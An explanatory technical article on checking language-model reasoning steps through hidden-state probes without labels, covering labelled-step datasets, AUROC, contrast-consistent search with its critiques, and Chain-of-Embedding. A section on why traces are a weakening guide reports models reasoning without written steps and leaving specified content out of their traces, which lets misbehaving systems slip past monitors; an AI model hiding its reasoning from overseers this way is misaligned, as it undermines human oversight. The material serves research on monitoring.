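# Checking a language model's internal reasoning for validity without ground-truth labels

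## Reasoning steps, hidden states and where labels are used

Large language models often work through a hard question in writing before they answer it. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and its steps can contain mistakes, such as a wrong sum or a conclusion that does not follow. Checking the steps by reading them requires people who understand the problem, which is slow and expensive when the problem is hard. Researchers have therefore tried using the model's internal activations to check the steps. These are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it writes but that never appear in the text, and they may differ between sound and faulty steps.

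The simplest way to look for such a difference is to collect steps that someone has already marked right or wrong and find a pattern that separates them. This works only where those marks exist. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) noted that most of their mathematics problems had easily checked answers, and they expected this not to hold in more complex domains. The harder problem is to detect valid reasoning without training the detector on ground-truth labels, meaning trusted marks made outside the detector. Several methods are said to do this, but whether they do depends on what counts as using a label and on what the detector actually measures.

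### Hidden states and probes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token in the text so far, the model holds a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model studied in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses 2,048 numbers per vector. The model updates each vector layer by layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard account, in which each layer adds two increments to the vector. One comes from an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other from a feed-forward sublayer, which transforms the token's own vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends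 it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning trace is the text the model generates this way before its answer.

The generation loop does not mark where one step ends and the next begins, so researchers divide the text themselves, usually at line breaks, though their methods vary. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) merged blocks of text until every step had at least 400 tokens, which is far more than one line of algebra.

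A probe is a small classifier that reads the hidden states of a frozen model and predicts some property. The linear kind computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a hidden state had only three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5. Then w·h + b = 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, and p is about 0.73. To train the probe, researchers supply many hidden states with labels and adjust w and b until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The weights w pick out a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it.

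The probe's formula is the same across very different studies, but what it detects depends on the labels used to fit it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) fitted it to the correctness of multiple-choice options, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fitted it to the kind of arithmetic operation in each step of a school problem. The latter also states that the main limit of a probe is that it tests whether information is present in the hidden states, whether or not the model uses it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that its probe reads the same vector from which the model computes its next token, but possibly at an earlier layer, so the probe can pick up information that never reaches the output.

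### Why not just read the trace

The obvious alternative is to read the reasoning trace, but this is becoming a weaker guide. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Its full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

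One of these properties is that models used to need written steps to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written steps to solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of a trace when instructed to, although they rarely managed it throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. The written reasoning may also be harder to read. The UK's AI minister, quoted in The Stack, said an independent review had found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret." OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better also reason better without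 a trace. OpenAI expects monitoring through the trace to get harder as models scale.

This strengthens the case for looking at activations, though perhaps less than it first seems. A detector that reads the hidden state at the end of each written step has nothing to score when a model solves the problem without writing any steps. It is most naturally used as a second check on the steps that do appear.

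### Four targets that are easy to confuse

Suppose a teacher has 3 boxes of 12 pens and 4 loose pens, and a model must say how many pens there are. The right answer is 40. The model writes three steps and answers 40:

| Step | Is the statement true? | Does it follow from what came before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 12 = 38. | No | No |
| 2. So the boxes hold 38 pens. | No | Yes |
| 3. With the 4 loose pens, that makes 40 pens. | Yes | No |

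The first error adds two and the second subtracts two. A statement is true if it holds in the world, while a step, judged on its own, is locally valid if it follows from what came before it. Here step 2 is false but valid, and step 3 is true but invalid, so a perfect truth detector would pass step 3, which a validity detector should flag. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives a less artificial example, in which a model states that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The inference is valid even though the Texas figure is wrong.

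Final-answer correctness gives the whole trace a single mark, based only on whether its answer matches the reference. The pen trace passes, and on hard problems many correct answers come from solutions with a faulty step. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts examine solutions by open models of the time. Among solutions with the right answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

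The remaining target is whether the model can still reach a correct answer from a given point. Subhnil and colleagues define this as the probability that a continuation sampled from that point ends correctly, so it depends on the model as well as the text. Step 1 is invalid whichever model continues from it, but a model that habitually rechecks its multiplication might get back to 40 most of the time, while one that never rechecks would usually carry on to 42.

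Published labels mix these targets, sometimes by definition. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators look for the first "significant error", a step that is incorrect or that prevents the right solution unless it is revised, and every later step then counts as incorrect. Under this rule, step 2 of the pen trace would be labeled incorrect, although it follows validly. *SCAN* (2025) counts a step as correct if at least one sampled continuation reaches the right answer, so step 1 could be labeled correct. Even if a probe trained on either set of labels scored well, it would be unclear which property it had detected.

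### Three datasets with labelled steps

Most claims about detecting bad steps depend at some point on human labels, many of which come from three datasets. The largest is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released at OpenAI. It contains about 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote to 12,000 competition-style mathematics problems. Human labellers marked a step neutral if it was appropriate, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. The labels therefore mix validity with usefulness. A valid step that makes no progress is not positive, and an unreasonable step may be negative even if it contains no mistake. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. To take part in the main phase, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening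 questions. This screening set a minimum level of agreement with the researchers but did not measure how often labellers agreed with each other.

The main phase supplied about 95% of the labels. Labelling stopped at the first negative step, so the negative step is always the last one labelled in its trace. This matters for anyone training a probe on these labels, because a score that only counted steps would always rank the negative step above the others in its trace. The researchers also chose convincing solutions with wrong answers, and only 13.2% of the solutions in this phase end correctly.

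ProcessBench, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is smaller and more careful. It contains 3,400 solutions from twelve open models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked the first error in each solution, or none. Errors include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications, so the standard is somewhat broader than local validity. The annotators hesitated on the harder problems, so the team gave them reference solutions. Up to five annotators judged each solution, and the team discarded the roughly 30% on which no three agreed. Among the solutions kept, the first three annotators all agreed on 95.9% of the error-free grade-school ones but only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark probably lacks the solutions that are hardest to judge.

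REVEAL, by Jacovi and colleagues at Google, covers general-knowledge questions, sports and rough estimation rather than pure mathematics. Its main part has 3,360 steps from 1,002 answers. Thirteen annotators, five per item, judged separately whether retrieved Wikipedia passages support the facts in a step and whether the step follows logically from earlier ones, taking all stated facts as given. Of the three datasets, REVEAL separates truth from local validity most cleanly. In the main part, 77.3% of answers contain a step that the evidence does not fully support, while 18.5% contain a logically incorrect one. Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.49 for factual support and 0.46 for logic. The team set aside 18% of answers because too few annotators agreed on some step.

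All three datasets have trouble labelling the steps that come after a mistake. ProcessBench marks only the first error, because later steps may be correct algebra on a wrong number. REVEAL doesn't define logical correctness for steps after a logically incorrect one, and PRM800K mostly stops labelling at the first mistake. In the pen trace, all three would record the error in step 1 but would give no usable label for the error in step 3, which makes the final answer correct.

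### Scoring a detector, and three uses of labels

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three valid steps scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two invalid steps scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The valid step scores higher in five of the six possible valid-invalid pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

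AUROC needs no threshold, and a detector can't raise it by always predicting the more common label. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, the property that the probes predict holds for only 17% of one model's hidden states, so answering "no" every time would be 83% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5. However, a high AUROC does not show what information the detector uses to rank examples. Subhnil and colleagues' probe for final-answer correctness reached 0.81 on both models they tested, while a baseline classifier given only eleven features of the written trace reached 0.78 and 0.77.

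Labels can enter this work at three points, most plainly in training, where they are used to set a probe's weights. A method that avoids this is commonly called label-free, but it may still use labels to choose a direction, a layer or a threshold. Subhnil and colleagues picked the two layers their probes read by checking which layers best predicted final answers. In ProcessBench, some step-scoring models output a number instead of a verdict, and Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the best result on the benchmark's own grade-school subset. They therefore tuned the cutoff on the same labels they used to grade those models on that subset, but not on the labels for the other three subsets.

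A method without labels may find an axis along which steps differ but be unable to tell which end is the valid one. Someone then has to choose the sign, and the choice matters: flipping the scores in the five-step example lowers the AUROC from 5/6 to 1/6. If the sign is chosen using the evaluation labels, the AUROC can't fall below 0.5. For five steps split three to two, an uninformative score would then average 0.73. This inflation shrinks with more data but grows if the same labels are also used to choose among dozens of layers. Making these choices on separate questions, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did for its probe settings, removes the inflation but still uses labels.

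The third point is evaluation, where labels are hard to avoid because without them nobody could tell whether a detector works. A method can use labels here and still be label-free, but the choice of labels determines which of the four targets the evidence is about. If researchers grade a detector by final answers, an alarm on the pen trace counts as a false alarm, even though two of the trace's three steps do not follow.

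## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth through negation

A statement and its negation cannot both be true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses this fact in place of labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed CCS because a model can write false text even when its hidden states contain the right answer. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions. A model trained to produce text people rate highly may make errors the raters cannot detect, so labels from those raters would not help much. But if the hidden states still represent which statements are true, a probe trained without labels might find that representation.

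### Building the pairs and removing "yes" and "no"

The method starts from yes/no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?" The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", to make a contrast pair. The researcher then runs the model on both texts and keeps the hidden state of the last token of each. One text in each pair is true and the other is false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which.

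The two texts also differ in a more obvious way, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from the hidden state of each "Yes" text, then do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose a hidden state had only two entries. The first is 5 if the text ends in "Yes" and −5 if it ends in "No", and the second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false.

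| Text | Hidden state | After subtracting the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22+59=237? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

The "Yes" texts have mean (5, 0) and the "No" texts (−5, 0), so the subtraction removes the first entry and leaves the second unchanged. The second entry is unchanged only because half of the questions have the answer yes. If every answer were yes, the means would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and the subtraction would reduce every text to (0, 0). Burns and colleagues balanced the two answers in each dataset, which requires labels. The forum post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that all of their experiments relied on this balance, and argues that a method that depends on it is not truly unsupervised.

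### The loss, and why it cannot tell true from false

A linear probe then turns each hidden state into a number between 0 and 1. Call it p+ for the "Yes" text and p− for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one pair the loss is

[p+ − (1 − p−)]² + [min(p+, p−)]²

and CCS averages it over all pairs. The first part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second is the confidence term, which is small only when at least one of the numbers is close to 0. Both are necessary. With the consistency term alone, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything and have a perfect loss, and with the confidence term alone it could answer 0 to everything.

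| p+ | p− | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The trained probe's score for a question is ½[p+ + (1 − p−)], and a score above 0.5 counts as yes. The score for the first row of the table is 0.9.

The last row has the same loss as the first, but its final score is 0.1. The loss requires the two halves of a pair to differ but doesn't specify which should be higher, so a probe that gives high numbers to true texts can have the same loss as one that gives high numbers to false texts. Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose between the two directions. They computed the accuracy both ways and reported the higher one, so no CCS probe can score below 50%.

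"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also describes a way to tell which of the probe's two groups is the true one without using labels. If the probe puts statements A and B in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false. The group that contains the combined statement is then the false one. The paper presents this only as a method that would work in principle, provided the model can handle such combinations. A few trusted answers would also identify the true group, but relying on just one would be risky. If a probe is right 71% of the time, which is about what CCS achieved, a single randomly chosen question would lead us to label the groups backwards 29% of the time.

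### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered the sentiment of reviews, the topic of a text, story endings, common sense and questions about a passage. The dataset closest to local validity is RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The baseline was zero-shot prompting, in which the model gets the question without examples and the answer to which it assigns the higher probability is taken. They calibrated this baseline by shifting its threshold until each of the two answers came up half the time. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

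The table gives accuracy in percent for the other five. The fourth column shows a simpler method that uses the same pairs, and the last shows a probe trained with labels, which serves as a ceiling.

| Model | Zero-shot, calibrated | CCS | Top principal component | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
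| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS gains four points on average, but more than half of that comes from T5. The average gain over the other four models is just under two points. CCS's accuracy also varies about half as much across prompt wordings. The gap between CCS and the last column is much larger than CCS's gain, so the hidden states contain much information about the right answers that CCS does not find.

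Transfer between datasets is better evidence that the probes detect something general. Burns and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, which had different tasks and sometimes different answer words. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset, so a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to explain the result.

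Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a set of absurdly answered questions before each prompt, including one whose answer placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is probably the most quoted result for CCS, but it is limited evidence that the probe can find the right answer when the output is wrong. The other five models hardly reacted to the prefix, and a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the strangeness of the text and not from any pull towards falsehood. The result also depended on which hidden states the probe used. UnifiedQA has one part that encodes the input and another that generates the answer, and with hidden states from the second part, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues did not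 test the method on models that actively deceive.

### How much the pairs contribute

The fourth column of the table shows results for principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the difference between the two hidden states of each pair and used the top direction as a classifier. This method has no consistency or confidence term, yet it scores within about a point of CCS. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) credits Scott Emmons with pointing out that this implies CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs, and that its loss function may not be very important.

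A short calculation explains why the two methods behave alike. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" half and the "No" half along some direction. After the subtraction of the means, both average zero, so

variance of (X − Y) = mean of X² + mean of Y² − 2 × mean of XY

PCA picks the direction for which this is largest. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that the first two terms are large when the halves lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the halves have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Farquhar and colleagues' claim that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely therefore seems a little too strong. Emmons's practical point still holds, because PCA is a standard method with no theory of truth behind it and finds nearly the same thing as contrast-consistent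 search.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that probes with random weights averaged about 75% accuracy on contrast pairs from some of the easier datasets. Part of this accuracy comes from using the test labels to choose the better sign for each probe. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95%, as CCS did in some of these cases, still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points are fair, but Roger's result still shows that 50% is the wrong baseline for CCS.

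Roger also ran the method repeatedly, forcing each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, twenty such probes were almost equally accurate. Burns and colleagues had not claimed that their direction was unique, but if many directions do equally well, low loss and high accuracy cannot establish that any one of them is the model's own representation of truth.

### Any property that flips will satisfy the loss

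Burns and colleagues justified CCS by arguing that few features of a model other than truth are likely to be consistent in the required way. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss is compatible with any yes/no property of the questions whatsoever. Take a property h that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the letter z. Now consider a probe that outputs h on the "Yes" text and the opposite on the "No" text:

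p+ = h and p− = 1 − h

Putting these into the loss gives

consistency term = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence term = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0

The loss is zero, its minimum, and the final score is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h. This probe answers yes to every question with a z in it. The argument depends on setting p− to 1 − h. The property can be irrelevant to the answer as long as the probe's output is reversed between the two halves of the pair.

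A second theorem starts from a probe that someone has already trained and from any list of answers one would like it to give. Wherever the two disagree, replace p+ with 1 − p+ and p− with 1 − p−. The probe now gives the desired answers and its loss has not changed. (Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a slightly corrected confidence term, which treats numbers near 1 in the same way as numbers near 0.)

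The theorems show that such probes exist, but as Farquhar and colleagues say, they do not show that a linear probe can take this form on a real model's hidden states, or that training would find it. A low loss is therefore no reason to believe that a probe has found truth, because training may have picked up a different feature.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts to see which feature that is. In the first experiment, they asked about the sentiment of movie reviews and appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and PCA did much the same.

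This is puzzling at first because both halves of a pair end in the same random word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give p+ = p− and have a high loss. Laurito and colleagues' explanation is that models may also represent combinations of features as directions of their own. The toy example could have a third entry that is 1 for "Yes" with "Banana" and for "No" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. This entry goes from 1 to −1 in a "Banana" pair and from −1 to 1 in a "Shed" pair, so it flips as the loss requires. Subtracting the means does not remove it, because half of the "Yes" texts end in each word and the entry averages zero. A probe that uses this entry has a low loss, and its final score depends only on the random word.

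Real data don't end in "Banana", so the second experiment used a more natural prompt. It introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly set to positive or negative. CCS, PCA and a simple clustering method all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The pattern was similar for most of the other models and datasets. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had been trained to follow instructions, was more resistant, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to have a clear effect. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion.

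In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's view of the text. Its examples showed Alice, now an anti-capitalist, giving the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave wrong answers about companies too, while doing relatively well on other topics. This is the most worrying case for using such probes on real text, because there is no stray word to remove. But the evidence is weaker, because PCA and clustering kept their accuracy on companies, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models. They also found an explicit opinion from Alice less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

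Probes trained with labels still worked well in these experiments, so the hidden states still contained the sentiment or the topic, but the unsupervised methods picked a more prominent feature. Unsupervised methods may not always do this. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to give false answers in certain contexts and found that probes on the middle layers, trained with or without labels, carried over well from truthful contexts to untruthful ones. Researchers at Anthropic tested CCS again in 2026, with competing features and unbalanced data.

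### A low loss with accuracy near chance

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found a similar failure without the planted distractions that Farquhar and colleagues needed. They paired plain sentences with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and trained CCS probes on the hidden states of LLaMA 30b. Such pairs are arguably closer to the idea behind CCS than questions with an answer attached.

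The loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013 at the three layers Levinstein and Herrmann report, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. At two of the layers, the probes gave plain sentences an average of 0.97 or more and negated ones an average below 0.04, so they had learned to recognise the word "not". Subtracting the means should have prevented this but did not. One reason may be that the reported probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes. Subtracting the means removes only the average difference between two groups, and a more flexible probe can use whatever differences remain. However, Levinstein and Herrmann tried many variants with similar results, and they accept that a better normalisation probably exists.

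They doubt that obeying the laws of probability would be enough to identify truth, because those laws hold for every proposition. For any statement x, the probability that x is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that x is false or not commonly believed, equals 1. A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" could therefore look perfectly coherent.

The property "true and commonly believed" can fail the consistency test, because CCS compares x with its negation, not with "false or not commonly believed". If x is a truth that few people believe, neither x nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for this property would output 0 for both, giving a loss of 1. The consistency term therefore rules out some properties other than truth, at least when the data contain surprising truths. It does not rule out "most people believe this", which has opposite values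 for x and its negation whenever most people believe one of them. This property matters most for the original purpose of CCS, which was to find out what a model has learned beyond what people would say.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair the method by changing the normalisation. They first average the two hidden states of each pair. Whatever flips between the halves cancels out in this average, including truth, while whatever the halves share remains, including a random word at the end. They then sort the averages into clusters of similar pairs, and subtract the means of the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each cluster. (They also rescale the values.)

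In the toy example, the "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs form two clusters. Within the "Banana" cluster, the third entry is 1 for every "Yes" text and −1 for every "No" text, so the subtraction now removes it. Information about truth remains because truth still varies within each cluster.

On Mistral-7B, the new normalisation worked well against random words. CCS's accuracy on the sentiment rose from 0.53 to 0.77 and PCA's from 0.51 to 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. With Alice's stated opinion, CCS's accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.77, but PCA's rose only from 0.68 to 0.69. Laurito and colleagues applied the new normalisation only in training and tested the probes with the old one, so testing them on a new question did not require knowing its cluster.

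The new normalisation targets features that the two halves of a pair share and that leak into the difference between them. It should do nothing about a feature that flips with the answer, such as what most people believe, because that cancels out of the averages exactly as truth does. Laurito and colleagues say their method does not separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge of a character it simulates. As an illustration, they told the model that a careful professor was answering, which raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.66 to 0.76 with the old normalisation and from 0.65 to 0.76 with the new one. This instruction should have made no difference if the probe read a fixed store of knowledge.

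### From statements to steps

Everything so far concerns statements that are true or false on their own. A reasoning step can be true without being valid, like the last step of the pen trace, so even a perfect truth detector would not be enough to check reasoning for validity.

Negating a reasoning step does not turn CCS into a validity detector, because the consistency term relies on exactly one statement in each pair being right, which holds for truth but not for validity. Suppose a trace about the pens contains the step "So the pens are blue," and neither this step nor "So the pens are not blue" follows from the problem. A correct validity detector would score both near 0, but the loss for that pair is about 1, about a hundred times the loss for scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Training would therefore push the probe away from the correct scores.

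The researcher has to negate the judgement instead of the step. The model would read two texts, each containing the problem, the earlier steps, the step being judged and the question "Does this step follow from what came before?" One text would end with "Yes" and the other with "No". Exactly one of these answers is right, so the loss applies again.

However, the hidden states now come from the model reading a finished step with a verdict attached, not from the model writing the step. This matters because, as Burns and colleagues point out, CCS needs a model that can evaluate the truth of an input and actually does so. Asking the model about a step may prompt an evaluation it never made while writing. The detector could still be useful, but using it would be closer to asking the model to grade its own work than to observing its reasoning as it wrote.

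CCS would have no pair to compare if a researcher skipped the extra question and just read the hidden state at the end of each written step. CCS is also sensitive to how a text ends. When Roger added "That's right!" after the answers, CCS became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, although probes trained with labels were unaffected. Reading the hidden states eight layers earlier helped. The steps of a real trace end in many different ways, so the choice of layer would matter, and the researcher would have to make it without labels.

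Imbalance between the two answers is a further obstacle, since in many traces most steps are valid. Suppose nine steps in ten are valid, and the second entry of the toy hidden states now stands for whether the verdict is right. Its mean becomes 0.8 for the "Yes" texts and −0.8 for the "No" texts. After the subtraction, the pair for a valid step sits at 0.2 and −0.2, and the pair for an invalid step at −1.8 and 1.8. Nine pairs in ten then hardly differ in this entry, while the subtraction does not shrink a distraction that divides the steps evenly. Balancing the data would solve this, but it requires knowing which steps are valid. Normalising within clusters could make the problem worse, because the clusters may separate hard problems, where most steps are wrong, from easy ones, where nearly all are right.

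Reasoning traces also naturally contain features that a probe could track instead of validity, as it could with Alice's opinion. A model may write "Wait, that can't be right" after some steps and "This confirms the result" after others. Steps also differ in length and in their position in the trace. Researchers who apply CCS to traces, as some have since done, can check for this problem as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice's opinion, by measuring how well the probe predicts both these features and validity.

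## Chain-of-Embedding: scoring an answer by how hidden states move between layers

CCS needs a contrast pair for every question and a probe trained on those pairs, and someone still has to decide which end of the probe means "true". Chain-of-Embedding (CoE) needs no pairs or training. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fixed formula that turns the hidden states behind an answer into one number, which should be higher when the answer is correct. The idea started from an analogy with people, whose deliberate thinking is slower and less direct than their intuition. If language models are similar, the hidden states behind a correct answer might change differently from layer to layer than those behind a wrong one.

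### The path through the layers

A model with L layers has L + 1 hidden states for every token, counting the one that enters the first layer. Wang and colleagues average each layer's hidden states over all the tokens of the answer. This leaves one vector per layer, h0, h1 and so on up to hL, which they treat as points on a path. For any two of these vectors a and b they compute two quantities:

M(a, b) = |b − a|, the distance between them

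A(a, b) = arccos(a·b / (|a| |b|)), the angle between them as seen from the origin

Some answers start and end further apart than others, so they divide each distance by M(h0, hL) and each angle by A(h0, hL). The simpler of their two scores, CoE-R, subtracts the scaled angles from the scaled distances and averages over the layers:

CoE-R = (1/L) × sum over neighbouring layers of [M(h_l, h_l+1) / M(h0, hL) − A(h_l, h_l+1) / A(h0, hL)]

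Suppose a model had only two layers, with h0 = (1, 0), h1 = (1, 1) and h2 = (0, 2).

| Move | Distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| h0 to h1 | 1 | 45° |
| h1 to h2 | 1.41 | 45° |
| h0 to h2 directly | 2.24 | 90° |

The two moves cover a distance of 2.41, which is 1.08 times the direct distance. Their angles add up to 90°, the same as the direct angle. CoE-R is therefore (1.08 − 1)/2, or about 0.04.

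The summed distances exceed the direct distance unless the path is straight, and the same holds for the angles. CoE-R is therefore high when the path makes a detour in distance without a matching detour in direction.

The other score, CoE-C, treats each move as an arrow whose length is the scaled distance and whose direction is the angle. The score is the length of the average arrow. (The paper's main formula leaves out the scaling, but its algorithm includes it.) In the example both arrows point at 45°, so CoE-C is their average length, 0.54. It would still be 0.54 if both angles were 10°, because turning all the arrows together does not change the length of their average. The angles therefore affect CoE-C only through how much they differ between layers. This may be why they add so little to it. Wang and colleagues compared CoE-C with a distance-only score, and on three of the four models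 the two were within 0.03 AUROC of each other in every domain.

### Results on whole answers

Wang and colleagues tested both scores on seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The six datasets were GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, CommonsenseQA and TheoremQA for reasoning, MMLU for knowledge, and Belebele for reading comprehension. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the reference.

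The table gives the average AUROC over the seven models. The two comparison scores, entropy and perplexity, measure how unsure the model was of its words. Entropy is high when the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens, and perplexity is high when it gave low probability to the tokens it wrote.

| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
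| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

CoE-C beats entropy by 0.06 to 0.09 in every domain and takes about a millisecond to compute once the hidden states are available. On MATH with Llama3-8B, both CoE scores reached about 0.75, while two classifiers trained on labeled data to detect factual errors scored 0.46 and 0.51. Outside mathematics, though, neither CoE score averages above 0.67.

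All of these figures concern final-answer correctness, and in the three multiple-choice datasets (CommonsenseQA, MMLU and Belebele) a model can guess the right answer. A score can also predict correct answers without detecting anything about the reasoning. If a model answered 90% of the easy half of a dataset correctly and 50% of the hard half, a score that depended only on whether a question was easy would have an AUROC of 0.74, about the same as CoE-C in mathematics. Wang and colleagues compared CoE with ten other methods, but none scored answers by length or question difficulty, so the results do not rule out this explanation for CoE's performance.

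### Labels set the direction

CoE has no weights to train and counts as label-free, but Wang and colleagues used labelled data to decide that a long path suggests a correct answer and a large angle an incorrect one. They sorted Qwen2-7B's answers on MATH, TheoremQA, MMLU and Belebele by correctness and compared the two groups. The correct answers had longer paths and smaller angles, which is why CoE-R subtracts the angles.

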